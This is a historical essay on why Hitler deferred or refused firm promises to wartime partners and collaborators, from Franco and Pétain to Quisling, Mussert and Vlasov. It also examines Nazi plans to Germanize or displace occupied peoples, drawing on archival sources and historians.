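The best evidence for the second premise, that a promise to one partner would offend another, comes from the autumn of 1940. Britain had not made peace, and Hitler was looking for ways to attack it in the Mediterranean and keep it out of north-west Africa. In late October he made a 3,700-mile diplomatic tour, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Mediterranean War Extended* (1940). He met Pétain's deputy, Pierre Laval, on the 22nd, the Spanish dictator Francisco Franco at Hendaye on the 23rd, Pétain at Montoire on the 24th and Mussolini in Florence on the 28th.

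Their wishes could not all be fulfilled, as the German documents in the U.S. Department of State's *The Spanish Government and the Axis* (1946) show.

| Country | What it wanted | Whose wishes this crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | Gibraltar, French Morocco, the Oran region of Algeria, larger colonies in the Sahara and the Gulf of Guinea | Britain's over Gibraltar, France's over Morocco and Oran |
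| Italy | Nice, Corsica and Tunis | France's |
| France | To keep its empire, or to receive something in exchange for what it lost | Spain's, Italy's and Germany's |
| Germany | Alsace-Lorraine, its former colonies, a raw-material empire in central Africa, bases in Morocco | France's, and Spain's over the bases |

Hitler came close to giving Spain a firm promise that September. In a letter to Hitler of 22 September, Franco quoted him as willing "to recognize the Spanish claims to Morocco", provided Germany got a share of the raw materials. Franco objected only to Ribbentrop's further request for two Moroccan harbours as German bases.

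Six days later Hitler had second thoughts. He told the Italian foreign minister, Count Ciano, that an agreement about Morocco might leak to the French. If they knew they would lose Morocco anyway, they might come to terms with Britain, and North Africa could then fall to the British. Hitler preferred to have the French stay and defend it. They had just shown that they would fight, beating off an attack on Dakar, in West Africa, between 23 and 25 September by British ships and the forces of Charles de Gaulle, the French general who had refused the armistice.

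A second example with invented figures illustrates Hitler's worry. Suppose that Germany would gain 6 if a secret promise of Morocco brought Spain into the war, but would lose 20 if the promise leaked and French North Africa was lost as a result. The promise is worth making only if the chance of a leak is below 6/20, or 0.3. If the chance is 0.5, the expected loss is 10, and Hitler should not make the promise even if he fully means to keep it. The earlier example concerned promises that a strong party would later want to break, whereas here the danger is that others might hear of the promise.

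At Hendaye, Hitler told Franco that nothing could be said about the peace until the war was over, because "one of Germany's opponents certainly had to pay for the war". He said France could have easier terms if Germany soon overpowered Britain, but if Britain offered a compromise, Germany would not go on fighting just to spare France. He said he had given Laval a "general formula" the day before and had avoided any concrete statement about territory.

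Hitler mentioned that the French might try to give up Tunis in return for guaranteed access to its raw materials. He thought this would be a fraud, because a country that had lost the territory would not get the raw materials when the time came. His own offers to Franco and Pétain had much the same flaw.

The secret protocol that followed the Hendaye meeting put the general formula into writing. Spain would receive African territory in the peace settlement after Britain's defeat, but only to the extent that France could be compensated elsewhere, and German and Italian claims on France would stand. The protocol did not define the borders of the territory Spain would receive.

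Pétain got a similar answer at Montoire. According to DBNL, Hitler wanted to use French submarines and African troops and offered France a share of the spoils, but France would still have to pay reparations. Pétain was evasive, pointing to his country's exhaustion and asking for the return of the prisoners. A firm guarantee of the French empire would have caused trouble when Hitler met Mussolini in Florence four days later, since Mussolini expected to take part of that empire.

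A clearer promise would probably not have brought Spain into the war. Orton (2021) argues in *Franco and Hitler* that Franco deliberately demanded territory in French Africa that he knew Hitler could not grant. The German ambassador in Madrid had thought otherwise in August, when he reported that Spain's June offer still stood. But Spain had made that offer when Britain seemed about to lose. On 7 December Franco refused to let German troops cross Spain to attack Gibraltar in January. He cited the British fleet, the danger to the Canary Islands and a shortage of about a million tons of grain, but did not mention Morocco.

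In February 1941 Hitler wrote to Franco that Germany could not "make any gifts" and that grain would follow once Spain had settled its entry into the war. Each man wanted the other to commit first. Hitler's caution over Morocco was reasonable given what he wanted from Vichy, but it may have done less to keep Spain out of the war than he supposed, because Franco had other reasons not to join.

### How far Hitler had decided about France

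Eberhard Jäckel and Robert Paxton did much to show that Vichy spent the war waiting for an offer that never came. In *Frankreich in Hitlers Europa* (1966), Jäckel argued that Hitler treated his arrangements with France as provisional and never meant to make it a partner. In *Vichy France* (1972), Paxton argued that the French proposed collaboration and Hitler ultimately rejected it. Both considered Hitler's deferral of a settlement important, but mainly as his method. Neither thought France would have received a generous peace if the war had ended sooner.

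The Hendaye record suggests that Hitler had settled the minimum France would lose and left the rest open. He listed the former German colonies, Alsace-Lorraine, Nice, Corsica and Tunis as losses the French expected, and he gave no sign that he would let France keep any of them. Any further French losses depended on whether Britain could be made to provide compensation instead.

Hitler really was postponing a decision on France's terms, but there was little French ministers could do to improve them. He encouraged the French to believe that helping him would earn them better terms, while telling Franco that the terms would depend on how the war with Britain ended. France could affect that outcome by fighting Britain, which Pétain was unwilling to do. Sending food and workers, or arresting people on Germany's behalf, did not give Hitler British territory to distribute.

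Hitler was not only trying to please Franco, since he was also explaining why Spain could not have a firm promise of Morocco. He may still have sounded harder on France than he otherwise would have, because he was talking to a rival for French territory.

### The Mufti of Jerusalem, 28 November 1941

In 1937 the British removed Haj Amin al-Husseini, an Arab nationalist, as Mufti of Jerusalem, the city's senior Muslim religious official. In January 1941 he asked Hitler for a statement recognizing the Arab states' independence and their right to unite and to stop the creation of a Jewish homeland in Palestine. On 27 October, Mussolini agreed to a joint statement along these lines, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Hajj Amin al-Husayni*. Hitler received al-Husseini in Berlin a month later.

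There are two accounts of Hitler's conversation with the Mufti. An official in Ribbentrop's secretariat wrote the German one, which Israel & Judaism Studies' *The Mufti in Berlin, 1941* dates to 30 November, two days after the meeting. Jewish Virtual Library's *The Holocaust* has the full text. The Mufti wrote the other in his diary, and the Center for Online Judaic Studies' *November 21, 1941 The Grand Mufti of Jerusalem* has it in English. That title puts the meeting on the right weekday, a Friday, but a week too early, probably because someone converted the Islamic date wrongly.

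The accounts agree that Hitler waited because a declaration would have to deal with Syria, a French mandate that British and Free French troops had occupied that summer. He feared that people in France would conclude that Germany meant to break up the whole French empire. De Gaulle would then gain support, and Germany would have to keep troops in the west that it needed in Russia. The same worry about French opinion had held Hitler back over Morocco a year earlier, when he was dealing with a different partner.

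The accounts also agree that Hitler would announce the liberation of the Arabs when German forces reached the southern side of the Caucasus. In the German version, he added that by then Germany could be indifferent to the French reaction. Pétain never got a condition as clear as this one, which the Mufti could follow on a map.

The two versions differ over what Hitler committed himself to. The Mufti asked whether they could at least make a secret agreement. According to the German official, Hitler replied that he had just given the Mufti "precisely that confidential declaration". In the diary, Hitler objected that a declaration known to several people would not stay secret. He said he had made few declarations in his life, unlike the British, and told the Mufti, "you can rely on my word".

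The simplest reading of the sources is that Hitler gave the Mufti an oral assurance but would not sign anything. The German record could be read to mean that Germany had secretly committed itself. But the Mufti, who wanted a commitment more than anyone, wrote in his diary that Hitler refused one and gave him a personal assurance. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's account, in which Hitler declined both a public statement and a formal secret treaty, is closer to the diary on this point.

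Elsewhere, the Mufti records a more generous assurance from Hitler, that Germany has "no ambitions in this area". This does not appear in the German text, where Hitler says only that Germany's sole objective, once its armies arrived, would be to destroy the Jews living in Arab lands under British protection. The Mufti may have remembered the sentence as more favourable than it was, or the official may have left out something that could later bind Germany.

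To show that his spoken promises could be trusted, Hitler told the Mufti that he had once promised the Finnish marshal Carl Gustaf Mannerheim that he would help Finland if it was attacked again. But in July, in front of Bormann, Hitler had been planning to annex Finland.

Hitler did not break his promise about the Caucasus, because German troops entered the northern Caucasus in 1942 but never crossed the mountains. German policy was not completely rigid either, since Ribbentrop and Ciano gave the Mufti a secret letter supporting Arab independence that April. After the Allied landings in North Africa and the German occupation of southern France in November 1942, French opinion could do Germany less harm. Hitler's main argument for silence had lost most of its force, but he still issued no declaration. This is only weak evidence that he had never meant to issue one, because his armies were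 about to retreat from the Caucasus and could not have liberated anybody in the Middle East.

### Quisling's peace treaty

Deferral explains Norway less easily, because a promise to Quisling would not have offended an important partner. Italy and Spain did not want Norwegian territory, and the promise would not have risked driving the French empire over to Britain. Hitler therefore refused him either to keep his choices open or because he had already made a choice that Quisling would not have liked.

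Germany was formally at war with Norway throughout the occupation. Borgersrud's *9 April revised* (2014) traces this to Hitler's decree of 24 April 1940 and notes that Hitler never reversed it, despite great efforts by Quisling's government. Quisling wanted a peace treaty and Terboven's recall, and in return he offered an alliance and Norwegian conscripts for the German front.

Quisling had plenty of chances to ask Hitler for a commitment. The two men met eleven times, four of them on state visits, according to a National Archives of Norway caption on Wikimedia Commons' *Quisling til Fornebo etter besøk hos Hitler*. German officials had at first intended to hand sovereignty to Quisling's new government at the start of 1942, but in mid-January Hitler decided to keep Terboven in charge. *The Kriegsmarine, Quisling and Terboven* (Mispelkamp, 1985) describes a quarrel in which other Germans wanted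 more self-rule for Norway.

| Date | What Quisling wanted | What he got from Hitler |
|---|---|---|
| February 1942 | A peace treaty, sovereignty and an end to Terboven's rule | Talks, but no treaty |
| August 1942 | Progress on the treaty | Postponement until the end of the war, and a ban on writing to Hitler directly |
| April 1943 | A statement of Germany's plans for Europe after the war | No treaty; reportedly a promise of independence once the war was over |
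| September 1943 | The same | A public message promising independence after victory, with an exception |
| January 1945 | More autonomy and less German interference | No settlement |

The Norwegian historian Hans Fredrik Dahl gives the most weight to Hitler's wish to postpone commitments in Quisling's case. In his account, Hitler turned down Quisling's proposals because he did not want any permanent agreement before the war ended.

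Dahl is also the main authority for the promise of April 1943. In *Norsk krigsleksikon* (1995), a Norwegian reference work that Dahl edited, he and Odd Aspheim write in their entry on the meetings between Quisling and Hitler that Hitler promised that month that Norway would regain its independence after the war. They describe this as the only known promise of its kind to an occupied country. But in his biography of Quisling, published in English in 1999, Dahl presents Hitler as unmoved by Quisling's complaints that April, and Quisling as feeling betrayed by the delay. Both accounts can be right if Hitler agreed to independence in principle but still refused the treaty Quisling had been asking for.

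The wording is much more certain for September. On the 26th Terboven read out a message from Hitler to leading members of Quisling's party in Oslo, and Oslo radio reported it. The Northern Advocate's *Hitler Proclaims Fanatical Resolve* (1943) and Papers Past's *Fanatical Resolve* print nearly identical English versions. In the message, Hitler declared it his "unchangeable will" that a national and socialist Norway should arise "in liberty and independence" after victory. Norway would give up to the European community only those functions "essential for the security of Europe for all time".

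This was a real, though deferred, promise, but Hitler did not list the functions Norway would lose or say who would choose them. Germany could have taken control of Norwegian defence, foreign policy, ports and police and still claimed to have kept its word. The promise was also for a "national and socialist" Norway, so it depended on Quisling's party, or something like it, staying in power.

The message also changed nothing at the time. Terboven kept his post and the state of war continued. On his last visit to Berlin, in January 1945, Quisling was still asking the Germans to stop interfering directly in Norwegian affairs.

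### Cheap promises after Stalingrad

Hitler seemingly had more reason to make promises as the war went worse. After Stalingrad, Germany badly needed soldiers and workers, and he could have offered independence to everybody, since he would probably never have to keep a promise that applied only after victory.

In March 1943, Ribbentrop proposed a European confederation of sovereign states that would guarantee each other's freedom and political independence. His list had thirteen countries, including Germany, Italy, France, Norway, Denmark, Slovakia and Croatia. The Netherlands and Belgium were not on it, although one of his diplomats, Cécil von Renthe-Fink, discussed adding them, along with the Baltic countries and even a Russia under Vlasov. Renthe-Fink thought Polish membership was out of the question.

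The plan was meant to reassure Germany's allies about their independence, weaken Allied propaganda and help the SS recruit soldiers in the occupied countries. Laval was enthusiastic. In return for little more than a statement of intentions, he offered Hitler territorial sacrifices in Tunisia and Alsace-Lorraine, writing that France would accept them to create an "atmosphere of confidence" in Europe.

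On 5 April Ribbentrop set up a committee of diplomats to prepare material for the settlement after the war. Hitler was not interested, and the plan went no further. Ernst von Weizsäcker, the senior official in the Foreign Office, recorded Hitler's reason in his diary on 5 May. Hitler considered all of Germany's neighbours enemies, and believed Germany had to get everything it could out of them but "cannot and must not promise them anything".

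Weizsäcker was passing on what Hitler had let officials know in confidence, so the exact words may not be Hitler's. If the substance is right, it counts against the argument that Hitler was only deferring a decision, because he was telling his diplomats that the people who wanted promises were enemies, not that it was too early to decide.

Even the confederation's supporters put off commitments. Ribbentrop wanted to hold the signing ceremony only after Germany had won a significant military victory, and the draft left disputed frontiers to later peace settlements. Hungary and Romania, for example, would have joined without knowing where their shared border would finally run. The plan offered a general assurance of sovereignty but omitted many of the details that would have given it value.

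The objection also depends on Hitler expecting to lose. Suppose that keeping a promise of independence would do him 10 units of harm if Germany won and none if it lost. Someone who put the chance of victory at 0.2 would expect 2 units of harm and might accept that to gain a few thousand recruits, but at 0.9 the expected harm would be 9. Promises after Stalingrad looked harmless to people who doubted that they would ever have to be kept, but Hitler was still making plans for victory.

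Hitler did shift slightly out of need. The message to Norway came less than three weeks after Italy's surrender became public, and its phrase about a European community resembles Ribbentrop's plan. But his deferral of commitments does not explain why Quisling got this message while Mussert, who led a similar party in a country that Nazi leaders also classed as Germanic, got nothing comparable.

Hitler did commit himself before final victory when it suited him, as in Slovakia and Croatia, where creating new states helped him break up Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia. He avoided only commitments that would disadvantage him later without bringing an immediate benefit he could not get another way.

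### How to tell "not yet" from "never"

Collaborators had to guess whether Hitler was undecided or hiding a decision. Historians can read what he told his own officials, which shows that he was hiding a decision about the occupied Soviet lands. In July 1941 he said that Germany would never leave them, and ordered his subordinates to act as though it might.

Germany's actions while it was supposedly waiting are also evidence of its intentions, since an undecided government has reason to avoid steps that are hard to reverse. In Alsace, German officials took such steps from 1940 while Hitler held back the formal annexation, and there is no sign that he was considering giving the region back. The evidence from Norway is more ambiguous. Germany left a separate Norwegian state in place, which made independence possible, but it also preserved the state of war, which would have let Hitler dictate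 terms to a defeated enemy.

A third approach is to look at what Hitler did once a stated reason for waiting had disappeared. His silence about Syria is hard to interpret, because Germany's military position changed at the same time as the French danger receded. The same problem affects France. By the end of 1942 Vichy had lost its fleet and most of its empire, so Hitler no longer had to worry that a harsh peace would drive them to the British. He could have announced his terms, harsh or mild, but he still preferred to have French officials work for him without knowing what the terms would be.

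This evidence does not settle whether Hitler's intentions for Norway matched his promise of September 1943 or the undeclared aims he had mentioned to Bormann and the others two years before. He made the promise publicly when he needed help, but mentioned the aims in private, where he had no audience to win over. The private remark is therefore better evidence of his intentions, though it does not reveal what the aims were. Finding that out requires looking at what Nazi leaders planned to do with the peoples they called Germanic.

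## Plans to Germanize or subordinate the occupied peoples

Nazi leaders meant to merge the peoples they called Germanic into an enlarged German state, and to settle Germans on the land of Poles, Ukrainians and other peoples to the east. If those aims were fixed, Hitler could not have bargained in good faith with Mussert or Bandera at any point in the war. Mussert wanted a Dutch state and Bandera a Ukrainian one, and neither could exist if Germany achieved its aims.

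On this argument, *C* in the earlier formula, which is what the strong party gives up by keeping its promise, is very large. When *C* was 10, the promise held as long as the strong party saw more than a 71 percent chance of needing its partner for another year. If *C* is 100 and nothing else changes, that chance has to exceed 96 percent, which means expecting to need the partner for about 26 years.

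Nazi leaders wanted to absorb the Dutch, Flemings, Norwegians and Danes, which they considered an honour for those peoples. But they wanted to expel, enslave or kill most of the Slavs who lived where Germans were to settle. Dutch fascists who collaborated therefore risked their country's independence, while Ukrainian nationalists risked the survival of most of their people.

### The Greater Germanic Reich

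On 9 April 1940, the day German diplomats assured the Danes and Norwegians of their independence, Hitler told Rosenberg, who noted it in his diary, that the Greater Germanic Reich would grow out of that day as Bismarck's Germany had grown out of 1866. In 1866 Prussia defeated Austria and took charge of northern Germany. Saxony kept its king but lost control of its army and foreign policy, and Hanover became a Prussian province. Hitler never specified which of these outcomes he intended for Norway.

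Hitler was blunter three years later, when he told party leaders that Europe's remaining small states were rubbish and had to go as quickly as possible, according to propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels's diary entry of 8 May 1943. Hitler had reportedly promised Quisling an independent Norway the month before, and he promised it publicly that September. The diary entry is strong evidence that he did not mean independence as Quisling understood it, although a status like Saxony's would have fitted the wording of the public promise.

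### Mussert and the Flemish nationalists

Mussert came to racial politics late. According to Orlow's *A Difficult Relationship of Unequal Relatives* (1999), he had not read *Mein Kampf* when he founded his party, leaned towards Italian fascism and at first admitted Jews. The party's share of the vote fell from 7 percent in 1935 to 4 percent in 1937, and as the party declined, Mussert moved closer to its racist wing. In 1936 he brought in Meinoud Rost van Tonningen, a decision he later regretted. Rost van Tonningen put loyalty to Hitler above loyalty to Mussert and was on close terms with Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS.

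Hitler received Mussert on 23 September 1940 and showed little enthusiasm for his league of Germanic states. According to the Dutch chronicle entry *Nederlandse SS opgericht*, Hitler consoled Mussert by saying that the Reichskommissar's task was to prepare the way for Mussert's party to take power. Twelve days earlier, Mussert had decided to set up a Dutch SS inside the party to help bring this about. In May 1942, with Himmler present, he swore its members in to Hitler personally. Mussert had thus committed these men to the leader of another country before his party had gained power.

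The ceremony alarmed some of Mussert's own officials. A German wartime report printed in *Nederlandse historische bronnen 1* describes a group around a party leader named Voorhoeve that campaigned against annexation. The group wanted a Greater Dutch state that included Flanders, or even all of Belgium and part of northern France. Mussert had wanted much the same, according to Joods Monument, a Dutch memorial site. The German reporter called Voorhoeve's ideas "separatist", although the Netherlands had never formally joined the Reich.

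Hitler saw Mussert again in December 1942, with Himmler, Seyss-Inquart, Lammers and Bormann present. Holocaust Controversies' *Hitler and Asiatic Races* (2017) describes Bormann's notes of the meeting, in which Hitler presented the war in the East as a life-or-death struggle against Asiatic races. Waikato Times' *Hitler's Plans* (1942) reported that Hitler put off the question Mussert cared about, saying that the future of Holland would have to await the settlement of Europe. Mussert left with the title "Leader of the Dutch People".

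Hitler promised independence to Quisling but not to Mussert, although Nazi leaders considered both Norwegians and the Dutch Germanic. Geography may explain the difference, since the Netherlands borders Germany and controls the mouth of the Rhine. Many German nationalists also thought of the Dutch as Germans who had separated from the rest in the seventeenth century.

The Flemings benefited somewhat from being classed as Germanic. In 1940 Germany sent most Flemish prisoners of war home but kept tens of thousands of French-speaking Belgians, many until 1945. Hitler told the military administration that July to favour the Flemings, but left the future of Belgium open. The Flemish National League filled town halls and administrative posts with its members, while the SS sponsored a rival movement, DeVlag, which wanted Flanders inside the Reich. Hitler declared Flanders a German province in December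 1944, when the Allies held nearly all of it, and put DeVlag's leader in charge.

The SS also changed its definition of the Germanic race when it needed to. Léon Degrelle, the leader of the French-speaking Belgian fascists, had raised a legion that fought well on the Eastern Front. In 1943 the SS reclassified the Walloons as Germanic and took over the legion. Their new status did not bring the Walloons a state either, and in December 1944 Hitler made Wallonia a German province as well.

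### The Czech decision of October 1940

Nazi leaders counted the Czechs as Slavs but planned to absorb many of them. On 15 March 1939, after Göring had threatened to bomb Prague, the Czech president, Emil Hácha, signed a declaration in Berlin that placed his people's fate in Hitler's hands. In the same declaration, Hitler promised the Czechs an autonomous national life. Germany then set up the Protectorate of Bohemia and Moravia, with a Czech president and government under a German Reich Protector, Konstantin von Neurath.

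Nineteen months later Hitler had decided that the Czechs would cease to exist as a nation. Neurath's state secretary, Karl Hermann Frank, explained the decision to an official conference in Prague on 9 October 1940. The army's representative there, General Friderici, reported it to the High Command in a top-secret paper, Nuremberg Trials Project's *Basic political principles in the Protectorate* (1940). Neurath had laid out three options:

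- Settle Germans in Moravia and confine the Czechs to what was left of Bohemia. Neurath thought this would only shrink the problem.
- Deport all the Czechs. He concluded that this was impossible within a reasonable time.
- Absorb about half of them, chosen for their racial or other value, partly by dispersing them as workers across Germany. The other half, above all those classed as "racially mongoloid" and most of the educated class, would lose all power and leave the country "by all sorts of methods".

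Hitler chose the third option and ordered that Germanization continue for years while "keeping up the autonomy of the Protectorate on the surface".

A Nuremberg prosecutor later told the court that the plan meant the "extermination" of the second half of the Czechs, according to the trial transcript on PHDN. Friderici's wording is vaguer. It includes eliminating people as well as shipping them out, which allows for killing but does not order the death of every second Czech.

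Friderici learned of the decision from Frank, not Hitler, but Frank was one of the men who would have to carry it out, and he had pressed for something like it. In his memorandum, the *Frank Denkschrift*, he had argued that Germany could not stand still forever and must one day go on the offensive against the Czech people, which would mean changing the Protectorate's constitution. Hitler adopted the aim without changing the constitution.

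Czech autonomy is the clearest case of a racial plan undermining a promise that Germany had made. Hácha remained president until 1945, with a Protectorate government under him, but the Germans arrested his prime minister, Alois Eliáš, in September 1941 and executed him the following June. In January 1942 they also remade the cabinet, with a German as one of its ministers. Hitler did not need to revoke Czech autonomy, because it suited him better to keep a Czech government working while German officials dispersed its people than to break with it openly.

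### The General Plan East

The General Plan East was a series of schemes for resettling eastern Europe that Himmler commissioned between 1940 and 1943. Heinemann, Oberkrome and colleagues, in *Wissenschaft, Planung, Vertreibung*, count five versions, four from the SS office for settlement and one from the Reich Security Main Office, the headquarters of the German police and security service. The chief planner was Konrad Meyer, a professor of agriculture in Berlin.

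The planners' figures vary. The security office's version of November 1941 called for deporting or killing 31 million people and keeping 14 million as slave labour. Yad Vashem, the Israeli Holocaust memorial, also gives 31 million, to be sent to western Siberia, and adds that 10 million Germans were to settle in their place. Müller (2022), in *Wissenschaft plant Kriegsverbrechen*, puts the number to be deported or killed at 30 to 40 million over 25 to 30 years. A footnote in a volume from Warsaw's Jewish Historical Institute gives 51 million, with a separate figure for each ethnic group.

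| People | Share the planners meant to remove |
|---|---|
| Poles | 80 to 85 percent |
| Belarusians | 75 percent |
| Ukrainians | 65 percent |
| Czechs | 50 percent |

The lowest and highest totals both leave 14 million people behind. Adding them gives a population of 45 million in one case and 65 million in the other, so the planners probably disagreed more about how many people lived in the area than about how many should stay. They also took the murder of the Jews for granted when they estimated the population. The German education site Lernen aus der Geschichte quotes an official in Rosenberg's ministry who pointed out in April 1942 that the security office's figures were right only if the five or six million Jews living there had already been "removed".

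Meyer's version of June 1942 emphasized the inhabitants' cooperation, which he wrote Germany could not do without. He proposed to move them onto other collective-farm land within the conquered territory instead of deporting them. They would own their new plots, and the more capable could rise socially. Heinemann and colleagues note that the plan still relied on huge forced-labour projects and on emptying the cities, which would have killed a large part of the population. Meyer was willing to offer individuals farms to gain their cooperation, but he did not consider letting any occupied nation govern itself.

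Germany never carried out the General Plan East as a whole, because the plan depended on winning the war. Its actions in occupied Poland show how serious the intention was. Between 1940 and 1944, German authorities drove about 800,000 non-Jewish Poles from their homes, settled more than 700,000 Germans in the annexed districts, and took 20,000 to 50,000 children to raise as Germans. Later versions of the plan also covered parts of western Europe.

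### The Ukrainian and Lithuanian governments of 1941

Bandera's deputy, Yaroslav Stetsko, proclaimed a Ukrainian state in Lviv on 30 June 1941, within hours of the German army's arrival. The proclamation pledged that the new state would work closely with Nazi Germany under Hitler's leadership. Stetsko and Bandera had not asked permission and evidently hoped the Germans would accept the state once it had been proclaimed. On 3 July Ernst Kundt, an official of the General Government, told Bandera that only Hitler could decide such matters and that the Germans were conquerors of Soviet territory, not allies of the Ukrainians. German police detained Bandera on 5 July and arrested Stetsko within another week. On 1 August Hitler attached Lviv and the surrounding region to the General Government.

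In Berlin, the Lithuanian Activist Front had planned a government under the former diplomat Kazys Škirpa. When its supporters proclaimed the government in Kaunas on 23 June, the Germans prevented Škirpa from leaving Berlin, so the literary scholar Juozas Ambrazevičius led it instead. The ministers ran what they could until 5 August, when the German civil administration made them stop. The Germans invited them to stay on as advisers, but most declined.

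Germany recognized neither movement, although both had been useful to it. Ukrainian militiamen took part in the pogrom that followed the German entry into Lviv, and Lithuanian insurgents killed Jews in Kaunas. In its last week the Lithuanian government drew up rules for confining Jews to separate districts.

The General Plan East cannot have caused these decisions, because Himmler's planners were only starting to extend it to Soviet territory. The minutes of a meeting on 16 July are better evidence, as they show that Hitler wanted both the Baltic region and Galicia as Reich territory. His plan for Ukrainian land ruled out a Ukrainian state, but belief in German superiority did not lead every Nazi to that plan. Rosenberg, the party's leading racial theorist, favoured a Ukrainian client state as a counterweight to Russia.

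Himmler was willing to exploit national feeling among the occupied peoples, but not to allow them statehood. In *Treatment of Alien Races in the East* (1940), a memorandum written after the conquest of Poland, he advised recognizing as many separate ethnic groups as possible, to split the population into fragments too small to resist. German officials could therefore encourage Ukrainian or Belarusian language and customs while their superiors planned to remove most Ukrainians and Belarusians.

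### Vlasov and the conference of 8 June 1943

In the spring of 1943 German officers sent Vlasov on speaking tours behind the eastern front, where he talked about a free Russia as Germany's partner. Hitler stopped the tours. On 8 June he told Keitel and the army chief of staff, Kurt Zeitzler, that Germany would never build up a Russian army, and he called the idea "a phantom of the first order". Part of the stenographic record of their conference survives in English as *Extract from notes of a conference of Hitler, Keitel, and Zeitzler*.

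Hitler's reasons in this extract are military and economic, not racial. He said that it would be much simpler to bring Russians to Germany as workers, which would release Germans for other duties, and that he did not want an army he had to stiffen with German troops. Later he said that without more coal, Germany would eventually be unable to make ammunition. He even wanted better treatment for deserters sent to the mines. The conference is good evidence that Hitler refused Vlasov an army, but weaker evidence that he did so because Vlasov was a Slav.

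In another passage, about Ukraine, Hitler was probably repeating someone else, since it begins "He said". The speaker was most likely Erich Koch, who governed Ukraine. He complains that he has lost 500,000 Jews, who were the only tradesmen in his area, and now has nobody to mend the workers' boots. He asks whether it matters more to teach Ukrainians this trade or to give them high schools "so that they can build up the Ukrainian state". The speaker opposed schooling because he saw it as the first step to a state. He also regarded the murder of the Jews as necessary, although it had wrecked the local economy.

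In 1916 Germany and Austria-Hungary proclaimed a Polish kingdom in the hope of recruiting an army, but very few Poles volunteered. Hitler often cited this as a mistake he would not repeat.

Vlasov's own staff thought the Germans were simply afraid of them. In *Escape from the Future*, the memoir of a Russian who worked for Vlasov's committee in Vienna, one of the committee's generals says in the winter of 1944 that the Germans feared Russian units at the front would desert to the Red Army. He says they also feared that so many Red Army soldiers would desert to Vlasov that his force would grow too strong and turn against Germany. The second fear had some basis, since Vlasov's first division joined the Czech rising in Prague in May 1945 and fought German troops there.

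Himmler, who had once ridiculed Vlasov, received him in September 1944 and backed a Committee for the Liberation of the Peoples of Russia, which held its founding congress in Prague on 14 November. The general in the memoir said the Germans had promised Russians working in Germany the same rights and rations as other foreigners, and an end to beatings and the special badge. When asked how the orders were working in practice, he answered, "Not too well". Keitel was reluctant to release Russian units, and Rosenberg's ministry encouraged rival Ukrainian and Belarusian committees. After a month in his post, the memoirist had concluded that he could expect only promises from the Germans, and perhaps good intentions.

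### How far to trust Hitler's table talk

Popular accounts of Nazi plans often quote Hitler's "table talk", in which he compares Russia to British India and says it would be madness to let subject peoples carry arms. The notes come mainly from Heinrich Heim and Henry Picker, officials who sat with Hitler at meals in 1941 and 1942. They were not stenographers and wrote up much of the talk afterwards. Bormann sponsored the note-taking and had his own interest in recording harsh views.

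Richard Carrier showed in *Hitler's Table Talk: Troubling Finds* (2003) that the translator of the 1953 English edition relied heavily on a French version, which departs from the German in places. Mikael Nilsson argues in *Hitler Redux* (2020) that historians should not treat even the German texts as Hitler's own words.

The table talk is therefore usable where other evidence supports it, but not as proof of exact wording or of a plan that appears nowhere else. The argument about the East does not depend on it. Hitler's remark about arms, for example, matches Bormann's record of a meeting held on 16 July 1941 to settle policy. From September 1942 stenographers took down Hitler's military conferences, so the record of June 1943 is much better evidence than the table talk.

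### Recruits without a state

By 1943 the SS was recruiting and arming men from several of the peoples Germany meant to displace. This suggests that Nazi racial plans were less rigid than they would have to be for the argument to hold.

| Group | When recruitment began | What their leaders wanted | What Germany gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonians | August 1942 | Independence, or at least autonomy | A legion, later a division |
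| Latvians | Early 1943 | Independence, or at least autonomy | A legion of two divisions |
| Bosnian Muslims | Early 1943 | Autonomy from Croatia under German protection | A division with its own imams |
| Ukrainians in Galicia | April 1943 | A Ukrainian state, or a national army | A division named after Galicia |
| Russians under Vlasov | November 1944 | A Russian state without the Bolsheviks | A committee and two divisions |

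Germany may have made these concessions because it needed help badly enough to set aside its racial aims, or because it was losing and didn't expect to have to keep its promises. The two explanations can be distinguished by what Germany handed over and when. If need was the reason, Germany would have given up something valuable immediately and had to live with the consequences if it won, rather than only promising things for after the war.

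Germany did relax its racial rules on who could carry weapons when it needed soldiers. Hitler had said in 1941 that only Germans should carry arms in the East, but by 1943 tens of thousands of Balts and Ukrainians were doing so in German uniform. He was still planning for victory then, so he had to take into account that there would be trained and armed Latvians after the war. The SS adjusted its racial theories to fit the recruitment. Himmler treated Galicia as a special case because it had once belonged to Austria, and some Nazi writers decided that Bosnian Muslims descended from the Goths.

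Germany did not give way on statehood. In November 1942 Bosnian Muslim notables asked Hitler for self-government, and were given an SS division instead. In 1943 Rosenberg proposed limited autonomy for the Baltic countries, and Hitler rejected it. Himmler told his officers in July 1943 not to call the Galician division Ukrainian, and the SS added the word to the division's title only in November 1944.

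Germany could also get many soldiers without offering a political reward. It conscripted a large share of the Latvians and Estonians it called volunteers. Nearly a million Soviet prisoners escaped death by serving the German army as soldiers, auxiliaries or camp guards, according to the historian István Deák in The New Republic. In the terms of the worked example, *f* (the service that force could extract) was high, so Hitler lost less by refusing to grant a state than the number of recruits suggests. But force did not always work. The SS tried to raise a Lithuanian legion in early 1943 and gave up because so few men came forward, and the Germans closed the universities in revenge.

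Recognizing Vlasov's committee, a Russian political body, appears to be the only concession that required no sacrifice from Germany, which by November 1944 held almost no Soviet territory to give up. Even then, the general in the memoir believed that Hitler opposed the committee and was merely not interfering with Himmler.

### Mazower and his reviewers

Mark Mazower's *Hitler's Empire* (2008) gives the fullest statement of the racial explanation. Mazower asks why Germany, unlike most empires, offered its subjects so little reason to accept its rule. According to Ziemann (2008), in *The Book of the Week*, three things set the eastern empire apart. The Nazis thought they were recovering land that Germans had once settled. They intended to replace the population, so they saw no need for a lasting accommodation with it. Hitler also refused outright to promise the subject peoples political freedom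 or to use their nationalism as a weapon against Stalin.

Ziemann adds that the Vlasov army, which Germany acknowledged as an independent force only in December 1944, never exceeded 50,000 men. That number is a poor measure of what Hitler had given up, because Russians who joined in the last winter of the war were joining the losing side. An offer in the summer of 1941 would have reached people who expected Germany to win. Deák thinks better treatment of the Russians could have won Germany the war. Nobody can test this, but he and Mazower agree about how much Germany may have lost through the refusal.

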